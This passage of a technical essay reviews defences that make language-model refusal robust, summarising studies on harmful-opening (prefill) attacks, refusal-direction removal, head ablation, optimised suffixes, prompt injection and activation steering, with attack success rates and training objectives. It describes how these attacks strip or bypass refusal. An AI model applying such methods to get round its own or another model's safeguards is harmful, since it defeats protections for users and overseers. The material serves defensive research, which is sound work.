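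The table shows results with 30% of the text altered. "Output change" is the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between what the model generates from the clean text and from the altered text. The other columns are rank correlations between a head's score for a function and how much its attention spread out. A negative value means that attention tended to spread less, or to narrow, in heads with higher scores.

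| Alteration | Output change | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 0.57 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

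Different alterations clearly affect different kinds of head, and shuffling separates these kinds most sharply. But a correlation shows only how heads rank by strength of response. A value of 0.61 is compatible with large or tiny shifts in attention, so the table cannot replace $\delta$.

In a second test, closer to what a defender needs, Chan and colleagues patched one head's output from the clean run into the altered run and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. They could do this only for random tokens and shuffling, because the other alterations can change the number of tokens. Heads with higher copying scores tended to restore more predictive accuracy, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The correlations were 0.73 and 0.51 when they used one average per head and controlled for its layer and the size of its weights.

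Chan and colleagues warn that these results don't establish a causal role for copying. Heads that copy may have more influence on the output than other heads for reasons unrelated to copying. The 16 measurements per head are also not independent runs, and the head analysis covers only GPT-2, which has no refusal training. I think the results make random tokens and shuffling worth trying for tasks that involve copying, but I wouldn't draw any conclusions about refusal from them yet.

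The output figures are useful for choosing alterations, because changes that preserve meaning differ in how much they disturb the model. Synonyms at 5% changed the output by only 0.13, while typos in 5% of characters changed it by 0.51, although people can read such text easily. When 30% of characters have typos, only about one five-letter word in six is left intact, and the check on the answer becomes doubtful. Typos also change how the text splits into tokens, so they may disturb many heads at once, which is the case where the toy model gains nothing.

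Random alterations also do less damage than chosen ones. Chan and colleagues used gradients to pick replacement tokens that raised the model's loss, and compared them with random tokens in the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens changed, the chosen replacements altered GPT-2's output by 0.25 and the random ones by 0.18. The chosen replacements did more damage in all six models tested. Training on them would disturb the model more per example, but an attack that maximises loss need not involve the head the defender is worried about.

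### Learning to refuse after a harmful opening

The best-known augmentation of this kind alters the beginning of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with one of two stock phrases on 96% of harmful requests. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of these requests. That fell to 2% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot", so a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin its reply.

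The weakness appears when someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases. Ordinary refusal data has no examples that would prevent this, because people don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues wrote such examples deliberately. Each has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $z$ and a refusal $y$, and the model learns to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

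$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,\, z_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

Half the time $k$ is 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to repeat its own earlier answers to harmless instructions, and $\alpha = 0.2$ gives that term most of the weight. The training used only 256 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded before and after this training, as judged by GPT-4.

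| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training had little effect on general ability, changing scores on six benchmarks by at most 2.3 points. It protected the model most consistently against the alteration used in training. Attacks using an optimised suffix, which the model had not seen in training, still succeeded about half as often as before on one set of requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still overcame the protection. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary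 but not sufficient.

"Deep" here refers to positions in the answer, not to layers or heads. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a model could use the same five heads to refuse at tokens 1, 20 and 100. An attacker who removed those heads from the weights would remove them at all three positions. Refusing mid-answer may instead require other heads, because the harmful text is then part of the model's input. Qi and colleagues measured how the model's output changed at each position, which cannot distinguish the two cases.

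Later work gives some reason to expect that recovery training relies on the same heads. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones much better than activations at the answer's own last token did, and the separation grew clearer as the answer got longer. If a model's activations already signal harm partway through an answer, recovery training may only have to connect that signal to refusal. That would be enough to defend against harmful openings, but the model would still depend on whichever components produce the signal.

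Like training on harmful openings, reordering the training data can produce this depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared reordering with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, the reordered training suppressed the harmful text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models.

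### Effects on attacks that edit the weights

Brugere and colleagues come closest to a test against component-targeted attacks. Their defence, INSEP, works mainly by making harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. It also includes a version of Qi and colleagues' augmentation. At each training step, every harmful prompt gets an opening drawn at random from a pool of 86, none of which appears in the tests.

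They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the defence removed. The "data only" version in the table drops the term that acts on the refusal direction and chooses training prompts at random. It still trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, to answer harmless ones as before, and to refuse after a harmful opening. The figures are harm scores from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs for the defended models.

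| Attack | Undefended | Data only | Full defence without openings | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusal direction | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Remove it and add an offset | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Remove several local directions | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Search for the best removal | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Harmful opening | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Surprisingly, training on data alone, with no reference to the model's internals, roughly halved the harm from removing the refusal direction (first row). Taking the openings out of the full defence raised that harm from 0.05 to 0.27, a larger increase than it caused for the openings attack. So augmentation can affect how well refusal survives an edit to the weights.

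The openings may not be what matters, though. When Brugere and colleagues kept them and dropped the training on plain refusals, harm in the first row rose to 0.26, almost the same as without the openings. Any additional refusal training might have worked as well. The fourth row is also unreliable, because a separate set of runs of the full defence scored 0.17 there, about as high as the version without openings. Data alone made the model more vulnerable to the removal of several directions, so a defender who tested only the offset attack would have wrongly concluded that data was enough.

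Adding harmful openings to the training data helped less with ReFAT, an earlier defence that trains a model with the refusal direction removed. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced ReFAT's harm score against such openings from 0.53 to 0.20, still twice that of the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues did not report whether the change affected ReFAT's resistance to weight edits.

Adding paraphrased and translated prompts to the training data made almost no difference to safety, measured as 1 minus the average harm over the attacks. Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP on Llama-3.2-1B, once with the original 1,627 harmful prompts and once with the extended pool of 5,056. Safety was 0.806 with the original pool and 0.813 with the extended one. With a different rule for choosing training batches, the figures were 0.784 and 0.783. Training on a separate collection of about 50,000 harmful prompts gave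 only slightly higher safety (0.821 and 0.796) and made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Brugere and colleagues nonetheless use the extended pool by default and write that a later search over training settings favoured it, but the settings they list for that search do not include the choice of pool. The comparison may also understate how much the paraphrases can help, because INSEP already acts on the refusal direction and may have left little for them to improve. They might do more for a model with ordinary refusal training, though given how the filter selects them, I doubt they would do much more.

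### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to train a model on perturbed inputs and then remove its task-specific heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) combines corrupted inputs with head ablation, but it flattens the attention of randomly chosen heads, one layer at a time, and does not look for the heads a task depends on. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) trains small models on noisy text and compares their attention head by head on passages with half the tokens replaced. But attention patterns are a poor guide to the effect of removing a head. Kadem and Zheng note that some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

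The experiment would not be expensive. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a small open model on plain prompts and another on both plain and altered prompts, for the same number of steps. They would then rank the heads again in each copy and compare the exposure curves. They should also train a third copy on alterations with $\delta$ near zero for the important heads. If its curve improved as much as the second copy's, the benefit would have come from more varied data rather than from disturbing the heads.

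## Training on counterfactual pairs

Paraphrases and typos leave the correct answer unchanged. A counterfactual pair changes it with a minimal edit. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, "The film was gripping" and "The film was tedious" make such a pair. If the model scores a review by adding up a weight for each word, the shared words cancel, and the difference between the two scores is

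$$s(x) - s(x') = w_{\text{gripping}} - w_{\text{tedious}}.$$

A defender could use pairs like this to train the model to refuse based on what makes a request harmful, rather than on wording that harmful requests happen to share. That should make the model more accurate about what to refuse. But it won't necessarily involve more attention heads in refusing, and there are reasons to expect it to involve fewer.

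### Designing the pairs

The designer first finds the words that determine the label. In "The film, a western, was gripping", the word that makes the review positive is "gripping", since plenty of westerns are dull. The designer then edits only those words to flip the label. To check the edit, someone who doesn't know the intended label labels the new sentence. Changing "gripping" to "long" would fail this check, because a long film can be good. Finally, the designer decides what share of the training data the pairs should make up.

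Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise texts so that the opposite label applied, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each of about 2,500 film reviews, and the researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%. Some edits replaced an adjective, others hinted at sarcasm, and some raised a rating from 3 stars to 8.

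The workers also edited examples of natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Three other workers then voted on whether each new label was right, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Workers took about five minutes to revise each review, and the whole project cost $10,778.

Two workers revising the same review mostly changed different words. On average, both edited only 25.5% of the positions that either one edited. The figure was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. A long review contains many signs of its author's opinion, so the first step has more than one right answer, and the worker's choice of signs affects what the model learns.

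### The dispute over whether pairs help

Kaushik and colleagues trained a small pre-transformer network on the original reviews, on the revised ones, and on both. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Revised | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

The network trained on original reviews barely beat chance on revised ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the workers left unchanged. Training on both sets largely fixed this, and a film's genre stopped predicting the label. BERT was more accurate than that network on revised reviews, but on sentence pairs its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when the workers had rewritten the first sentence.

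These results are open to doubt because the combined training set was larger than either of the others, and the revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews. A fairer test would compare training on pairs with training on an equal number of ordinary examples, using unedited text for evaluation.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets: 1,700 original sentence pairs, 8,300 pairs made up of those originals and their edited versions, and 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI, the dataset the originals came from. They then tested the models on MNLI, which covers the same task with text from ten other sources.

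Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary examples worked just as well. On test sentences with an added negation, the model trained with edits did worse than both the model trained on the originals alone and the one trained on ordinary examples. The edits probably gave no advantage because edited copies repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. If writing a new example takes as long as editing an old one, as Huang, Liu and Bowman assume, a developer gains nothing by paying for edits.

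### How editing one feature can hide another

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation that goes beyond repetition. Their argument uses a linear model, and a version with three features is enough to follow it. The label $y$ is either 1 or −1. Two features are valid, meaning that they track the label everywhere. The third is spurious and tracks it only in the training data. Each feature is the label multiplied by a strength, plus noise with variance 1:

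$$x_1 = m_1 y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = m_2 y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y + \text{noise}, \qquad m_1^2 + m_2^2 = 1.$$

The model predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features. Least-squares training on unedited data gives the weights

$$\left(\frac{m_1}{3},\; \frac{m_2}{3},\; \frac{1}{3}\right),$$

so the model relies partly on the spurious feature. Now suppose an editor copies every example, reverses both valid features and flips the label. The spurious feature stays as it was, so it now occurs equally often with each label and predicts nothing. Its weight falls to zero, and the weights become $(m_1/2,\; m_2/2,\; 0)$. This is the result that the designer of the pairs wanted.

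But if the editor reverses only the first feature, the second also stays the same while the label flips. To the model, it looks exactly like the spurious feature, and training removes both:

$$\left(\frac{m_1}{1+m_1^2},\; 0,\; 0\right).$$

Let $a = m_1^2$ be the share of the valid signal that the edits touch. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the ideal model, on data where the spurious feature no longer tracks the label. Without any edits the error is $1/6$. With edits to the first feature only, it is

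$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

The error is $1/3$ when the edits change a fifth of the valid signal ($a = 0.2$) and about 0.056 when they change four fifths, which are twice and a third of the error without edits, respectively. These formulas imply that edits reduce the error only when $a$ is above 0.5. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767, which does not follow from their set-up, but with either value, edits to a small part of the valid signal increase the error.

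They found the same pattern in real data. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. The table shows percent accuracy on test examples of each type. "Words" means replacing a few words, and "phrases" means replacing a short phrase.

| Trained on | Words | Insertions | Phrases | Quantities | Negation | Deletions |
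|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word edits or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit but reduced it on most other types. The largest drop was 14 points on negation, after training on insertions. Training on phrase edits reduced accuracy less, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose.

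The same experiment went better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Training on word edits improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including phrase edits, where it rose from 69.0% to 80.8%. BoolQ is a different task, but the share of edits in the training data was also smaller, at 683 of 9,427 examples (7%) compared with half in the table above. The ordinary examples that made up the rest would still have encouraged the model to use the features that the edits did not change.

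The benefit also depended on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, training on SNLI edits improved accuracy on MNLI, but with more examples, training on ordinary data worked better. On BoolQ, adding more edits eventually lowered the score on outside data.

Editors can introduce new spurious patterns. The quickest way to create a contradiction is often to insert "not". Among examples with a negation word in the second sentence, the share of contradictions was even higher in the edited data than in the original data. A model trained on the edited data scored 49.6% on a test designed to expose reliance on this pattern, while a model trained on unedited data scored 57.5%. This probably explains Huang, Liu and Bowman's poor result on negation.

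Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021) also found that variety helps in toxicity detection. In *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, they varied several attributes of the text instead of one, which raised accuracy on subsets of the data by up to 7% over existing methods. The objections to counterfactual pairs therefore apply mostly to pairs made with narrow edits.

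### From features to attention heads

Joshi and He's argument is about features of the text, but it suggests a risk for attention heads. In their model, training on edits to one feature removes the weight on the other valid feature and increases the weight on the edited one. At $a = 0.2$, the edited feature's weight is 2.5 times as large as it is without edits. If a different head detects each feature, the same training would concentrate the behaviour in a single head. This is an inference, since Joshi and He measured accuracy and did not remove any heads.

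The toy models of refusal, with their threshold of 0.5, show how it could happen. Model A relies on the first head alone, doubling its output, while Model B adds the outputs of both heads. Suppose the first head responds to "my neighbour's" and the second to "pick the lock", and the training data contains this pair:

- "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" (refuse)
- "How do I pick the lock on my own door?" (answer)

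Both heads output 1 on the first request, so both models score 2 and refuse. On the second request, only the second head outputs 1, so Model A scores 0 and answers, while Model B scores 1 and refuses. With the same loss as before, applied to a harmless request, A's loss is 0.47 and B's is 0.97. Training on this pair therefore favours Model A, which fails completely when an attacker removes its first head. Ordinary paraphrases of the first request would not have favoured Model A, as long as both heads still responded to them.

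Model B's backup was crude because it triggered refusals of all requests about picking locks. Removing it reduces over-refusal, which is the purpose of the counterfactual pair. The drawback appears only when someone disables the first head and the backup is no longer there to trigger a refusal.

More varied edits would not restore the backup. If the training data also included a request to paint the neighbour's door, which the model should answer, the model would have to refuse only when both heads respond. Model B could do this by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, but removing either head would then lower the harmful request's score from 2 to 1, and the model would answer it. More varied edits fix the problem that Joshi and He describe, in which the model ignores valid features, but they can leave the model dependent on every head that detects one of those features.

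For redundancy, a defender needs several heads that each detect the same feature. Training on counterfactual pairs doesn't directly encourage this, because one head with twice the output produces the same scores on every pair as two heads.

A small experiment could check how much of this applies to real models. Researchers could use Joshi and He's sets of 1,400 examples to train one copy of a model on insertions, one on all types of edit and one on unedited text, then compare the three exposure curves. A steeper curve for the copy trained on insertions would support the inference.

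Activation patching also uses counterfactual pairs to find the attention heads that carry a distinction, so a defender could write one set of pairs for both training and patching. They would need to keep some pairs out of training, because otherwise they would be ranking the trained model's heads using examples it had already learned.

### Pairs written by language models

Human editing is slow and expensive, and by 2023 researchers were already prompting GPT-3 to write pairs in bulk. In *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automate each step of the design for natural language inference:

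1. A classifier trained on the original data reads an example, and the method selects the three spans of the first sentence that receive the most attention in its last layer.
2. A language model replaces one span at a time, aiming for a different label.
3. The classifier scores each rewrite by how much more probable the new label has become. The language model then trains to prefer the best rewrite over a randomly chosen one that scored below a threshold.
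4. The researchers keep the improved model's rewrites that score above the same threshold and retrain the classifier on them together with the original data.

A weight $\lambda$ controls how much the rewrites count in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{rewritten}}.$$

On a difficult subset of SNLI, the classifier's F1 score was 58.3 without rewrites. With rewrites from a 14-billion-parameter model, it rose to 64.9 at a weight of $\lambda = 0.6$, then fell to 60.9 at $\lambda = 1$. With rewrites from a 7-billion-parameter model, the best score was 61.4, at $\lambda = 0.4$. The scores at the best weights are also the reported test results, so the search over weights may have inflated them a little.

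The comparison also lacks the control that Huang, Liu and Bowman used. The method added as many as 16,403 rewrites to 20,000 originals, but no model in the comparison was trained on the same number of additional ordinary examples.

For a defence against component-targeted attacks, the selection steps are a bigger worry than the missing control. The classifier both picks the words to edit and checks whether the label has flipped. Edits will therefore tend to fall on features it already uses, and the check will discard flips it misses. By Joshi and He's argument, this could strengthen existing dependence on those features and weaken the use of others. A defender who copies this method for refusal should let people or a different model choose at least some of the edits.

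Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) deal with part of this problem in *COBA*. They found that different classifiers rely on different words. On film reviews, all the classifiers had a top-five word in common in fewer than 10% of cases, although two or more of them usually did. The method therefore uses a vote, treating words that are important to most of the classifiers as determining the label and words that are important to only a few as spurious.

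A language model then breaks the text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It changes the statements that contain the winning words, keeps those that contain the spurious words, and writes a new text with the opposite label. The new text need not closely resemble the original, so one example can yield many varied texts. Jin and colleagues call this counterbias augmentation.

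*COBA*, which does not require minimal edits, was about as accurate on human-edited reviews as an earlier method that does. BERT scored 52.3% without augmentation, 86.1% with the earlier method, and 87.2% with *COBA*. Augmentation that reworded the text but kept the label produced most of the same gain on new kinds of text. For a model trained on long film reviews and tested on short ones, AUROC rose from 63.2% to 83.2% with *COBA* and to 83.0% with the label-keeping augmentation. The gap was wider on restaurant and business reviews, where *COBA* scored 74.0% and the label-keeping augmentation scored 71.6%.

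The vote can also fail, because a word that matters to only one classifier may still be a valid sign of the label. If the method keeps that word while flipping the label, the model learns to ignore the word, just as it would from an incomplete edit. For refusal, this could remove the minor signals that would serve as backups.

Content moderation is closer to refusal, because the two versions of a text differ in whether they break a rule. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) uses the consensus of several language models to identify the words that break the rule, rewrites those words to comply, and keeps only the rewrites that a second check classifies differently from the original. On advertisements and toxic comments, training with these rewrites raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 6.3 points and made classifiers harder to fool with adversarial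 triggers. The benefit peaked at a proportion of rewrites that depended on the task. Together with the results on $\lambda$, this suggests that a defender should try several proportions, starting well below half.

### Harmless requests matched to harmful ones

A defence that uses the refusal direction needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the designer has to decide how similar they should be. As a rough model, treat each activation as the sum of a part due to the topic and a part due to harmfulness. The difference between the averages is then

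$$\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} = (t_{\text{harmful}} - t_{\text{harmless}}) + c,$$

where $t$ is the average topic part and $c$ is the contribution of harmfulness. If each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, the topic parts roughly cancel and $c$ remains. If the harmless prompts are general requests about cooking or grammar, the direction mixes topic with harm.

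Measurements by Brugere and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the topic part is large. They found a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even at the first layer, before the model could have computed whether to refuse. They conclude that it tracks the prompts' content. After INSEP training, this direction still separated the prompts, but removing it led to an average harm score of only 0.036.

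For INSEP itself, they considered three kinds of harmless prompt:

| Harmless prompts | Relation to the harmful ones | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions on distant topics | 52,002 |
| WildJailbreak | Near misses: harmless requests phrased like harmful ones | 50,050 |
| "Twin" prompts | Matched in content to each harmful prompt | One per item |

They selected the distant ones. INSEP draws its harmful and harmless prompts independently, so the final defence does not use counterfactual pairs at all.

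Their scores for Llama-3.2-1B can be used to compare near misses with distant prompts more closely, with harmful prompts from WildJailbreak in both cases. Under one rule for choosing training batches, safety was about the same with near misses as with distant prompts (0.795 against 0.796), but the model did not refuse 83.6% of difficult harmless requests, compared with 78.8% for distant prompts. Under the other rule, that share was the same for both, and safety was lower with near misses (0.788 against 0.821). Neither kind of prompt is clearly better on this evidence, and the comparison does not include the matched prompts.

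The choice of distant prompts may also reflect how Brugere and colleagues tested the defence. Their attacks mostly estimated the refusal direction from the same pool of prompts that INSEP trained on, so a pool that suited the attack would have scored well. When the attacker used a separate collection, average harm was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model, which suggests that the defence can withstand a change of collection. A defender should also test an attacker who estimates the direction from matched pairs, because that estimate would be less affected by the prompts' topics.

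### Matching activations across a pair

All the methods so far train on the model's answers, apart from INSEP's term for the refusal direction. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) instead train a model to have the same activations on both prompts in a pair. One is a plain harmful request and the other is the same request in disguise, for instance as a question from a chemistry teacher. This is meant to make the model ignore the disguise. The model should refuse both prompts, so these are not counterfactual pairs in the strict sense.

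If $x$ is the plain request and $\tilde x$ the disguised one, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)} \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(\tilde x)[l,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x)[l,t] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h[l,t]$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, $\theta_0$ is the original model, which stays fixed, and $\theta$ is the model in training. The sum covers every layer but only the tokens that end both prompts, usually about six. These mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. A second term holds the activations on harmless prompts where they were.

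Shah and colleagues used activation training on five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with about 100 pairs for each model. Prepared jailbreaks then succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five. The researchers also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against undefended models and almost never against three of the defended ones. Training a model on the same pairs to reproduce its own answer to the plain request protected it much less reliably. Activation training lowered general knowledge scores by a few points.

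Results were weaker against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker still succeeded in 37.0% of cases after activation training and 57.4% after training on answers. On one of the Gemma models, neither method was effective.

The defence appears to act before the model starts reasoning. When the researchers replaced a defended model's reasoning with text in which the undefended model had already decided to comply, the model trained on activations still refused, while the one trained on answers often complied. This helps against attacks on the reasoning, but it also means the decision to refuse may depend on a few token positions.

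To see what the training had changed, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the defended and original models' activations at those tokens:

$$d_l = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta[l,t] - h_{\theta_0}[l,t]\big]}{\big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta[l,t] - h_{\theta_0}[l,t]\big]\big\rVert}.$$

They then added $\alpha d_l$ to the original Qwen3-8B at later layers, or subtracted it from the defended version. At $\alpha = 1$ this had little effect. By $\alpha = 10$ the original model refused nearly all jailbreaks, and the defended model complied with most of them. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero up to $\alpha = 5$ and reached about 21% at the strongest setting. Other models showed the same pattern.

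Someone with access to the activations can therefore undo a defence that works well against text by subtracting a large multiple of a single direction. The test is not a realistic attack, because computing $d_l$ requires the undefended model, and anyone who has that model can use it instead. An attacker might be able to estimate a similar direction from the defended model alone, by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The result also does not establish that abliteration would succeed, because abliteration projects a direction out, which is a weaker intervention than subtracting a large multiple of it.

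The loss doesn't protect individual heads either. It compares only the residual stream, so any combination of head outputs with the right sum satisfies it.

Shah and colleagues suggest finding the layers, heads and tokens that matter most for the defence and training only those, which could take less compute and preserve more of the model's general ability. But if there are only a few such heads, training only them could make the defence easier to remove by attacking those components.

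## Varying the refusals a model is trained to give

Paraphrases and counterfactual pairs change the prompts in the training data, but a defender can also keep the prompts and vary the refusals. Ordinary refusals are short and similar. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that "I" opens the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers. For Qwen3-8B, the same is true of "I" and "As" together.

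If a model always refuses in the same words, a single internal signal may be enough to produce the refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore expect longer, more varied refusals to spread the signal over several directions, so that an attacker who removes one direction weakens refusal less.

### Extended refusals

To test this, Abu Shairah and colleagues gathered 4,289 harmful prompts from four public collections. GPT-4o wrote a three-part response to each: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. The researchers added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the 10,000 examples. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, for example, a trained model explains what email spoofing is, declines, and then gives its reasons.

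They then attacked each model by removing a refusal direction computed from that model. They tried directions from different layers and token positions and used the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table shows results on 550 harmful questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Refusals, before → after attack (%) | Coherent replies after attack (%) | MMLU, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
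|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
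| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

Incoherent replies can't explain much of the defended Llama-2's higher refusal rate under attack. Even if every incoherent reply had been counted as a refusal, the model would still have refused coherently at least 81.8% of the time, compared with 20.7% without the defence.

The attack did more damage to two of the defended models than to their originals. Llama-2 lost 4.6 points on MMLU, and the perplexity of the smallest Qwen nearly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become intertwined with the model's general abilities. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen doesn't fit that account well, since it kept refusing and lost only half a point. The researchers' method of choosing directions may also have added to the damage. When no direction removes refusal cleanly, a rule that picks the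 direction with the largest drop in refusal can choose one that mostly harms the model.

A more serious gap is that the researchers compared the defended models only with the original chat models, which had no extra refusal training. Some of the gain from extended refusals could therefore come from more refusal training of any kind. Testing this would require fine-tuning a second copy on the same 4,289 prompts with one-line refusals. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, which matters for models that went from refusing 93% of harmful requests to refusing all of them.

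### How one opening word could produce one direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a mechanism for the link between wording and geometry. To choose the next token, a model takes its final activation $h$ and scores each token $t$ by the dot product of $h$ with a vector $w_t$. It then turns the scores into probabilities $p_t$. If the training answer begins with token $r$, the loss on that token is $-\log p_r$, and its gradient is

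$$\nabla_h\big(-\log p_r\big) = \sum_t p_t\, w_t - w_r.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes $h$ towards $w_r$ and away from the average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently expects. When every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt pushes $h$ towards the same vector, whereas refusals with sixteen different first tokens would push it towards sixteen vectors.

Training changes weights, though, so the activations may not move exactly as this gradient suggests. To check this, Labunets took one small training step per prompt on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and measured how the activations moved. In the middle layers, steps on refusals moved them along the refusal direction, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The match was partial. At layer 7, the main axis of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56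 with the refusal direction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Stable rank

A test of the hypothesis needs a measure of how concentrated the refusal signal is. Take each harmful prompt's activation, subtract the average activation on harmless prompts, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the strength of the signal along a set of perpendicular directions, strongest first. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square:

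$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

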